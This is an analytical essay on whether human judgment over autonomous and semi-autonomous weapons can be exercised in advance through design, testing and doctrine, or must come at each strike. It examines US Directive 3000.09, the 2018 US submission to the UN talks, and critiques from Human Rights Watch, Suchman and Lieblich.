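# Human judgment over military force: exercised in advance through design and doctrine, or at each decision

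## At what points can a human decide about the use of force?

Human judgment over military force means people choosing what a weapon strikes, when it strikes and how much harm to bystanders they will accept. Modern armed forces divide these choices among many people. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, places the critical decisions at strategic, operational and tactical levels, where those at one level can influence those at another. Weapons that find their own targets spread the choices further, because the engineers and technicians who develop them help determine their effects, along with the officers who use them (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2021). Governments have held expert meetings on these weapons since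 2014 under a UN treaty that restricts particular conventional arms (Digital Watch, *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, 2020). Much of the argument is about when in this chain of decisions human judgment has to happen.

People can exercise advance judgment, before anyone knows the particular case, by designing and testing a weapon, writing orders for its use or limiting where it may operate. They can also make an individual decision about one target or action, based on the facts of that case. For example, an officer might make a rule that gunners may fire on any aircraft that comes within five kilometers and does not answer the radio. The officer chooses those criteria without knowing which aircraft will turn up. A second officer might then see that one silent aircraft is trailing smoke and descending toward an airfield, and decide to hold fire because of a fact the first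 officer left out of the rule. However, people who write rules usually have time, can consult lawyers and engineers, and can restrain those who will later be tired or frightened.

### Kinds of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and people routinely confuse the categories, according to a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The United States has its own definitions in a directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose its own targets and engage them with no further action by an operator. (An engagement is one application of force to one target.) A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if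 an operator watches it and can override it; the Department calls that kind "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Department reads "specific" narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a target group but a model of tank does not. A fire-and-forget munition guides itself to its target after launch with no further human input. US policy still classes it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected.

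An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect a target profile, a pattern such as a radar signal or a heat shape. Boulanin and colleagues observe that because the surroundings supply part of the trigger, the people who configure and use the weapon may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike.

Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system is not autonomous as such if it detects a possible target and presents it to an operator, who then chooses whether to engage. When built into a weapon, this function fits the US directive's definition of semi-autonomous, which expressly covers cueing potential targets to operators. A stand-alone program that ranks buildings for a planning staff is probably not a weapon system at all, in which case the directive does not apply to it. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington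 research institute, discusses treating a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would need a new definition. The directive's wording dates from January 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war places three duties on those who carry out an attack, the legal unit of violence, which may contain many engagements.

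The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves are also protected.

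The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if it is expected to harm civilians, so somebody has to compare the harm with the advantage.

The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

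How early a person may make these assessments is a question on which states disagree.

### From requirement to abort

The first decision comes years before any shot, when a military decides that it needs a weapon. In the United States, operational commanders report what they lack, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses the requirement. They know the threat, such as anti-ship missiles arriving in large numbers, but not which war the weapon will be used in or how well engineers will build it.

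The armed service that wants the weapon then settles its design, usually with a contractor's engineers. They choose the sensors, write the target profile, decide what the weapon does when a reading is unclear, and lay out the operator's screen and controls. They know a good deal about how the intended target looks to the sensor but much less about what else will look the same.

If the weapon recognizes targets by machine learning, developers also choose the examples it learns from, and somebody labels them. A person who labels a pickup truck with a mounted gun as hostile has made a small decision about force, perhaps without thinking of it that way. The developers know what examples the collection contains, but they often do not know which features the trained model relies on, or how it will respond to trucks in another country, under snow, or behind camouflage designed to fool it.

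Next, the U.S. Department of Defense requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and to look for behavior that nobody anticipated. Testers learn how often the weapon fails only in the conditions they try. An enemy has every reason to look for conditions they didn't think of, and testers cannot know how often the weapon will fail in those.

Before a state adopts a new weapon, government lawyers examine its legality in a weapon review. They study its design, intended use and any test results to assess, among other things, whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, for instance because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. They cannot tell whether a future attack with a lawful weapon will be lawful, since that depends on circumstances that do not exist yet.

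Senior staffs then write doctrine, a force's standing guidance on how it fights and uses its weapons. They know how the weapon has performed and what trained crews can do with it, but they are writing for wars in general. Rules of engagement, which are narrower, are orders stating when, where, against whom and on whose authority people may use force. Political leaders and senior commanders can tailor these rules to a particular operation, knowing the enemy, the region and the political limits but not the individual targets.

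A commander in the field decides where to deploy the weapon, for how long and in what mode. The commander may have maps, current intelligence and weeks of observation of civilian traffic, but does not know who will enter the area after the weapon is in place.

What a person knows at launch or activation depends heavily on the type of weapon. A crew that fires a fire-and-forget missile at a tank may see the tank at launch and miss only what changes during the flight, when a bus might pull up beside it. An operator who activates an autonomous weapon may see no target and have only a target profile, an area, a period of time and an expectation about what the area will contain.

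The next point is each engagement, when a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the specific target or group. An autonomous weapon instead fires when sensor data match its target profile, without a new human choice. A person who is present can still get the facts wrong, as Ramos (2026) shows from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters closing in, and Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. It fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still wants people to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

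The last point at which a human can decide is during the engagement, when a supervisor can abort it if the designers provided for that, the communications link holds and there is time. Puscas stresses the interface, meaning the displays and controls through which operators monitor, override or deactivate a system. Supervisors may have no independent way to check what the display shows them. According to Digital Watch, most participants in the debate agree that human control should amount to more than the chance to abort an attack at the final moment.

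### A gun and a list

A warship may carry a radar-directed gun to shoot down missiles. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last three kilometers in ten seconds, and several may arrive together, so the captain sets the gun to fire automatically. By then, the designers have fixed the speeds and headings that will trigger it, and testers have measured how well it tells missiles from other things. The fleet's doctrine describes when to use the automatic mode. The captain, who knows what traffic is nearby, has chosen when to turn it on and has blocked the gun from firing into the sector where the ship's helicopter is flying. When a missile comes, nobody decides to fire at that missile, but an operator watches and can stop the gun. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It exempts such weapons from the senior review it requires for most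 other autonomous weapons if they defend crewed vessels and target equipment rather than people.

An officer at a headquarters might see a list of thirty buildings that an AI system proposes to strike. Each strike needs the officer's approval, so the officer makes thirty individual decisions. Before the list appeared, developers chose which signs, such as phone traffic or parked vehicles, raise a building's score, and someone senior set the score at which a building goes on the list. The rules of engagement already fix how much expected civilian harm the officer may accept without asking a superior.

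With an hour for the whole list, the officer has two minutes per building. That may be enough time to open the imagery, find out who slept there last night and remove the building from the list. If so, the approval is a substantive decision, meaning one in which the person has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. An officer who sees only an address and a score also approves each building individually, but lacks the information needed to decide against a strike.

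### Two positions, and how they combine

The United States and some other governments hold that people can exercise judgment over force when they design, test and authorize a weapon, write its rules of engagement and choose where to deploy it, so no one has to approve each strike. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a separate human decision for every engagement. Australia presented a similar view at the UN talks in 2019, calling it a "system of control". Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) describes this approach as a series of control points, from a weapon's conception to its retirement, that together are supposed to provide enough human oversight to meet legal standards.

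Critics hold that someone has to judge each particular case. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that fielding weapons without meaningful human control delegates life-and-death decisions to machines. *Targeting People* (2019), from the British campaign group Article 36, describes attacks in which the planners do not specify when and where force will be used, and sensors and algorithms carry out the human decision by matching data to profiles encoded beforehand. In *Stay In Command Transcripts* (2025), from the Australian campaign group SafeGround, a speaker asks that operators understand the surroundings and what the weapon might identify as a target, and have time to deliberate. Some critics add that if the advance judgment is thorough, the person who approves a strike has nothing left to decide.

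A force can use both methods on the same weapon. Puscas lists three forms of control that delegates to the UN talks now widely recognize: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may strike; limits on the environment of use; and human interaction with the weapon while it operates. The speaker in the SafeGround transcripts wants predictability and reliability built into the weapon, as well as an informed operator. A rule set in advance can also require an individual decision. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to stop or get further input from an operator. Similarly, the captain of the warship could let the gun fire unaided at anything faster than 200 meters a second but require a person's approval for anything slower, which might be an aircraft with people in it.

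How much people must rely on judgment in advance, and how much on judgment at each decision, depends partly on when the relevant facts become available. A designer can decide years ahead that an incoming anti-ship missile is a fit target, because that will be true of each one. But people can find out whether a family has recently moved into a building on a target list only by looking at that building shortly before the strike.

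## What is the official case for exercising judgment in advance?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lets people exercise judgment in advance. Most of the United States' published reasons for this are in a paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2018.

### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Department rewrote it in January 2023. The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15. It adds ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group that helps officials through reviews, but according to Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, it imposes no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further intervention by a "human operator", according to the text FAS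 (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted at the time. The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this changes little because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Under the main rule, designers must build both kinds of weapon so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" in the text or say at what stage people must exercise that judgment.

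Several other duties make the rule more specific. Besides testing each weapon, the armed services must certify that they have trained its operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review their training and doctrine periodically, so that commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy is interfering with it. The operator's display must show which actions the person must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. This last duty matters for advance judgment because the people who designed and tested the weapon considered only certain uses, so nobody has exercised judgment in advance about the others.

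The directive also in effect requires someone to decide, before any particular strike, what level of unintended engagements is acceptable. One of its aims is to minimize failures that lead to such engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary defines "minimizing" as reducing these engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach by never firing.

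### The senior review

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the first review, the officials can examine only a design and some plans. They verify that the design would let people exercise appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", that it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Because the wording includes planning, the reviewers can count judgment that people exercise before they use the weapon.

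At the second review, officials need a demonstration that the weapon, its displays, its doctrine and its training allow appropriate judgment in practice. Testers must also have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. If the Department later substantially changes the algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

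Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, if they target only equipment
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

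These weapons must still meet the rest of the directive, including its rule on human judgment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unguided munitions.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and what the reviewers must verify, but not the basic rule on human judgment. Congress has since enacted a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, which lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

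Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon over several months how it was carrying them out, but the Pentagon did not answer. Readers of the directive can learn what reviewers must ask, but not which answers have satisfied them.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that to keep up with changes in AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim of the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The deadline for the update was September 3. It is unclear whether the Department met it, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

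Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also wrote that a foreign adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The United States might then lose access to bases in the country where the incident happened.

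Gallego lists compressed testing and curtailed judgment as separate worries, but they overlap for an autonomous weapon. If no one will choose individual targets, people exercise much of their judgment during testing and review, so shortening those stages also limits that judgment.

### The reasons the United States gave in 2018

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) starts from the aim that weapons should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, because people who can rely on a weapon to do what they intend can also use it lawfully. The paper calls the directive "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes "decisions" related to targeting. It then gives several reasons why this is compatible with human judgment, but some of them show only that people can exercise judgment in advance.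 To show that judgment in advance is enough, an argument would also have to show that nothing a person could learn later would change the decision.

The paper first argues that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. Its examples are three defensive systems, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air defense system. Less human involvement may be more appropriate for these because they can strike incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner can.

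This is some evidence that advance judgment is enough for incoming missiles, which are all appropriate targets and leave little time to approve each shot. But a weapon can also hit the wrong target quickly and accurately. The same paper mentions studies of Patriot batteries that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. It concludes that such failures often come from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedure could prevent. If so, safety still depended partly on what the operators did at the time, even with a weapon that the paper offers as a model for less human involvement.

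The next argument is that judgment differs from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet exercise little or no judgment, by "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Automation might even improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the wider situation. This is a good argument against treating a button press as proof of human judgment. It does not show that judgment in advance is enough, because giving the operator more time and better information is another remedy for reflexive approval.

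The paper also argues that a machine can sometimes carry out a person's intentions better by taking control from them. Its example is the U.S. Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, which the Air Force calls "controlled flight into terrain". When the system detects that a collision is imminent, it takes over the aircraft, avoids the collision and then returns control to the pilot.

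This example shows that engineers can act on a person's intention in advance, but it is an unusually easy case. Engineers know that practically no pilot wants to hit a mountain on any flight, while whether a commander wants to destroy a particular truck may depend on who is driving it and what is parked beside it. Errors are also more serious with weapons, because a collision system that takes over unnecessarily usually causes only an unwanted maneuver, while a weapon that fires when it should not may kill someone. The analogy works best for targets that the commander would want to treat the same way every time.

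A further argument explains how people can make legal judgments about targets they have not seen. According to the United States, nobody has to program a machine to work out whether something is a military objective. People can settle that question beforehand and then confine the weapon to places or signals where the answer holds. For example, they could restrict a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters complex that is itself a military objective, much as artillery crews fire at an area of land. Or they could give it a sensor for a radio frequency that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not. (Some homing munitions already work in this way.)

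This argument comes closer than any other in the paper to explaining when advance judgment would be enough. It would be enough if the facts people establish beforehand settled every case the weapon will meet. But those facts must remain true, and in one of the paper's own examples they do not. If the two sides negotiate a cease-fire after a commander authorizes an attack, a strike on the authorized target could count as an unintended engagement. The American answer is to make the weapon finish within the commander's intended time, or else stop or ask an operator. That reduces the risk, but a cease-fire could begin within that time.

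Finally, the United States maintains that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people who use autonomous weapons remain accountable for the decision to use force. But being accountable for a strike doesn't mean that a person considered the relevant facts, and an officer can be responsible precisely because they failed to do so.

The passage on responsibility limits the American claim, however, by requiring the commander who uses the weapon to make the judgments that the law demands, including those on distinction and proportionality. On the American view, engineers, testers and lawyers can therefore do some of the judging years ahead, but a commander who knows the operation must still decide whether to use the weapon there, even if nobody decides on each target.

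### How governments describe control

The United States still avoids the term "human control". At the March 2026 session of the UN talks, more than 70 states backed a binding rule that people must keep "meaningful human control", or exercise judgment and control suited to the context, from a weapon's design through its use. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that the law of war does not require a fixed standard of control and that such a standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities.

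"Good faith" means being honest, and "care" means taking enough trouble. A planner could satisfy both months before a strike. Neither term specifies what information the planner must have or how recent it must be. The wording therefore fits advance judgment well, but it would do little to help anyone decide whether a particular planner had exercised enough judgment.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them when necessary. The directive's text is somewhat weaker. It requires clear procedures for deactivating functions, and its AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. But the ability to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs is part of the definition only of operator-supervised weapons, and an autonomous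 weapon does not have to be operator-supervised.

A British framework quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". A British defense policy of November 2024 uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for the use of AI, which the alliance revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British term "control" sounds stricter than the American wording, but if the context determines how much human involvement is needed, a British commander may have about as much latitude as an American one.

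Russia has said at the UN talks that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode of operation or deactivate it. It also says that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. This position gives states wide latitude to exercise judgment in advance, and the mention of a higher-level system suggests that a person need not always be the one to intervene.

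China put more emphasis on termination in a 2022 paper for the talks, which divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable, which would make the category very narrow. An army could then keep a weapon out of that category by fitting an off switch, even if nobody judged individual targets.

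### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense policy bill that would write much of the American approach into law. The draft would direct the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, subject to conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Department would have to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive only requires designers to make such judgment possible.

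The draft also requires that the design and use of these systems let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them adequate data to monitor it and must record how it selected its targets. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and these requirements are an attempt to provide one. They come closer to setting a minimum standard than anything in the directive. Even so, an operator supervising fifty weapons at once might not have time to use these controls.

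Some other provisions would support judgment in advance. The draft would put the senior review into statute and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could show reviewers where earlier judgments had gone wrong. It would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, which may leave reviewers with little test evidence.

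None of this is known to have become law. The committee finished its draft on June 10, and the House passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Both chambers have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it. A later spending summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the policy bill by its Senate number, which is weak evidence that Congress had not finished with it.

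### A standard without a minimum

The main weakness of the American standard is that it sets no minimum of human judgment for any class of decision. Suppose the Army wants a drone that will search a district for twelve hours and destroy any rocket launcher its camera recognizes. The reviewers might require someone to check the district for civilians an hour before launch, require a person to confirm any target near a house, or decide that good test results and a trained commander are enough. The directive's rule on judgment allows all three, although they would expose residents to very different risks.

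The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities, including "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons. It has no similar provision for people, such as a minimum time for a planner to have or a maximum age for the information a planner relies on.

In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that rapid advances in technology could make a fixed minimum standard obsolete soon after states adopted it. It added that a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with future technology, pose less risk to civilians than the alternatives. A rule based on today's technology could then keep the safer weapon out of use. The United States preferred that states exchange practices and review each weapon under the general principles of the law of war.

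This reply has some merit. A rule that a person must approve every shot would have made ships less safe from missiles, and if a machine became much better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, requiring a soldier's approval might lead to more civilian deaths. However, the argument about obsolescence is stronger against a treaty than against national policy. Treaties are hard to amend, but the Pentagon can revise its own directive, and since June 2026 it has had orders to review it every year. Some minimum requirements also don't depend on technology. A requirement to find out, shortly before striking a building, whether people are sheltering inside would still make sense with better sensors, which would make it easier to meet.

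American officials and legislators also draw fixed lines. The directive's exemptions for operator-supervised weapons apply only to those that target equipment, however good the technology for recognizing people becomes. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the committee evidently did not expect progress in AI to make that rule obsolete. These examples suggest that a minimum can be practical if it covers a narrow class of decisions, though they don't show where other lines should go. The Lieber Institute article, which is fairly sympathetic to the American position, also recommends minimum review protocols and tiered control requirements for high-risk functions.

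A flexible standard can work without a minimum if people can see how officials apply it. Courts often use vague words such as "reasonable", and published rulings gradually show what those words require. The senior reviews could do the same for "appropriate", but according to the DefenseScoop report of June 2026, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive, or to which weapons. Other governments, and even a commander who receives an approved weapon, may have no earlier decisions to show them how much judgment was enough.

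## Does judgment in advance leave individual approval with anything to decide?

Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire from a town. Years ago, engineers defined a rocket launcher in its targeting software as a truck of a certain length, with rails on its back, that has recently given off a burst of heat. The rules of engagement let a brigade officer approve a strike on a launcher if the strike is likely to kill no more than three civilians. One evening the software matches a truck behind an apartment block. It works out several ways to strike the truck, discards those that exceed the limit and ranks the rest. The top option is to strike within ten minutes with a small guided bomb, with two expected civilian deaths. The officer has a screen and a button to approve the strike.

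This is an individual decision, and it involves a good deal of human control by one scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe five levels, from a person selecting and attacking targets to a program doing both without further human involvement. At the second level, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. The officer's decision is at one of these two levels, depending on how many options the screen shows. But the scale shows only who takes the last step, and critics of advance judgment suspect that other people have already made every choice that matters by then.

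There are really five complaints here, and some are much better than others.

### The facts may have changed

In a statement to the UN talks in 2025, Human Rights Watch agreed that people do not need absolute control over a weapon, but argued that the value of preset limits depends on how far ahead people set them, and that meaningful control has to come at the time of the attack, not long before. Whoever uses the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as the surroundings change quickly. In the town, the estimate of two deaths might come from a week of watching the apartment block, and so not count the guests at a wedding a family is holding upstairs tonight.

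An obvious reply is that commanders have always given orders in advance. An artillery commander may order a battery at dawn to shell a crossroads at noon. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, answers a version of this reply by arguing that the gap between the human decision to fire and the impact is negligible with bullets and shells, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for long periods in which circumstances change. That answer covers the shell's flight but not the six hours between the order and the firing. During those hours, a forward observer or someone else may see a bus at the crossroads and call off the fire. Orders given in advance have worked as well as they have partly because the people carrying them out could notice such changes.

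The objection that advance judgment goes stale is therefore weak against a ship's gun that the captain switches on for a few minutes as missiles approach, but strong against a weapon that searches a district for two days. Critics tend to overlook that the objection also applies to individual approval. An officer who approves a strike minutes beforehand may be relying on information that is a week old, in which case deciding late does not help.

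### Rules need interpreting

Even an officer with fresh information has to work out how the rules apply to it. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016), an anthropologist who has studied AI for three decades, argues that military rules always need interpretation in a specific situation. People who write orders cannot know the exact conditions of combat, so they leave the orders somewhat vague and rely on soldiers to judge on the spot how to apply them. Suchman thinks orders work because of this openness. Programmers, by contrast, must specify the conditions for each action unambiguously. The law of war gives them little help, because it essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman sees no way to turn that definition into a recognition algorithm.

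Suchman also borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who wrote about the American missile defense program of the 1980s. Engineers can verify that software meets its specification, but simulated tests cannot establish whether the specification suits the conditions the software will meet. A truck hauling steel beams away from a burning building may have the length, rail-like shapes and heat that the specification requires of a target. Targeting software that matched the truck would then be doing what its specification requires.

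Part of Suchman's case is out of date. In 2016 she saw no progress toward machines that understand open-ended situations, and thought machine learning would not help because it still relied on data in specified formats. AI models can now interpret photographs and ordinary language without anyone writing out the conditions. Human Rights Watch makes a more cautious version of the argument in a passage on the policing of protests, where it writes that autonomous weapons could not be "pre-programmed or trained to address every situation".

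But if a model works out for itself how to treat a situation that its developers never considered, neither they nor the commander judged that situation in advance, however well the model interprets it. Article 36 (2015) made the related argument that the law is addressed to people, so a machine's calculations are not legal judgments. Lieblich adds that if commanders can foresee exactly how a weapon will behave, it is probably too simple to meet the law's complex standards, but if they cannot, they have not exercised discretion over what it does.

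The best answer to Suchman is that people interpret badly too. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and controls negative emotions, although decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and physical limits distort real decisions in combat. A rule that someone wrote calmly may work better on average than a frightened gunner's decision. Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan, for example, fired on the wrong location.

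But a rule's good average results offer little assurance in a case its author never imagined. Heller's point is also weaker for people outside the fight. The brigade officer may be in a hurry, but is in a headquarters, not under fire on a mountain.

Suchman sets aside defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device, and that boundary seems about right. People can write a rule in advance when the exceptions are few and known. In Ramos's example of the opposite case, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and somebody has to interpret that scene when it happens.

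### A standard that excludes nothing

If any earlier human choice counts as judgment over force, then every weapon is subject to human judgment, even a landmine, because an engineer chose its fuse and a soldier buried it. The American directive is open to this objection because it does not define "appropriate". The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out this gap on the blog Duck of Minerva within days of the first version in 2012. In its review of the 2023 version, Human Rights Watch added that the text does not make clear who decides.

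The same review cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. The reason may only be that there was nothing to review. The Congressional Research Service explained that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons.

Defenders can fairly reply that the American position does not count every earlier choice as sufficient. A commenter on Carpenter's post predicted that the Pentagon would promise to use these weapons only where well-informed commanders had judged the risk to civilians proportionate. The United States had indeed left that judgment to the commander by 2018, and the directive also bans some uses, those for which a weapon has not been tested and approved. But that ban comes from a separate clause, and the word "appropriate" adds little to it.

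"Meaningful human control," the phrase critics favor, is also vague. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, recommends requiring such control but calls the phrase useless, and potentially harmful, until someone refines what it means in practice. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, note that a broad reading could cover human involvement at any stage, including design. They adopt a narrower one, in which an operator can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

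Vague wording can be remedied. Cook proposes assessing each weapon by time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would make a high level of human control the default and allow exceptions only where states agree on them internationally. Even an army acting alone could write a limit such as "for no more than an hour, and only inside this valley", which would exclude some uses. So elasticity is a strong objection to the American wording but a weak one to advance judgment itself. Still, anyone who thinks judgment in advance is enough should be able to name a weapon, or a use of one, that their standard would rule out.

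### Everyone judges a part

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as the gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates. NATO's version for preplanned strikes has six phases. The strike in the town depends on earlier work by four people: an engineer judged that rails and heat are good signs of a launcher, a lawyer cleared launchers as a category, a general set the limit of three deaths, and an analyst supplied data about who lives in the block. Each may have done the job well, but none asked whether destroying this truck tonight is worth two lives, and the officer may assume that somebody did.

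In *Missing in Action*, Bassok (2016) describes a similar problem with military lawyers. Bassok argues that armies become more likely to carry out certain manifestly unlawful orders as lawyers approve more operations and soldiers lose their direct view of the battlefield. A well-known Israeli test, quoted by Just Security, relies on soldiers to refuse orders marked by "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart." A soldier who sees only a marker on a map and a lawyer's clearance beside it may not react that way to an unlawful order.

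Governments often answer with rules about responsibility. According to the Lieber Institute, the American view extends accountability to those who design or approve the weapon. The state is also responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve AI, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). But several people can share responsibility for a strike that none of them considered as a whole.

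A better reply is that people can inspect and correct a rule. The United States recommends considering all stages of a weapon's life together, because a research laboratory might solve a problem that appears in use, and new rules of engagement might solve one that appears in development. If the launcher profile keeps matching trucks that carry steel beams, engineers can rewrite it once and the correction will apply to every later strike, whereas a gunner's bad guess leaves much less to correct.

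This is an advantage of judgment in advance, at least for recurring errors that somebody notices, but it comes too late for the driver of the first truck. To catch that error before the strike, someone must be able to look at the whole case, and in this example only the officer can.

### What people owe the target

The last complaint would remain even if the facts were up to date and the rules were good. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions whom Heller quotes, held that the decision to use force is so grave that a human being should "decide afresh" each time.

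Lieblich gives this a legal basis by comparing modern war to government administration. Powerful states now often fight in places where no government can protect the residents, and Lieblich thinks this gives the attacker some of the duties that officials owe to the public. Officials must consider each case and may not bind their own discretion in advance, partly out of respect for the person affected. Some argue that a weapon's programmers have already exercised discretion, but Lieblich sees that as the problem, because nobody then exercises it in real time.

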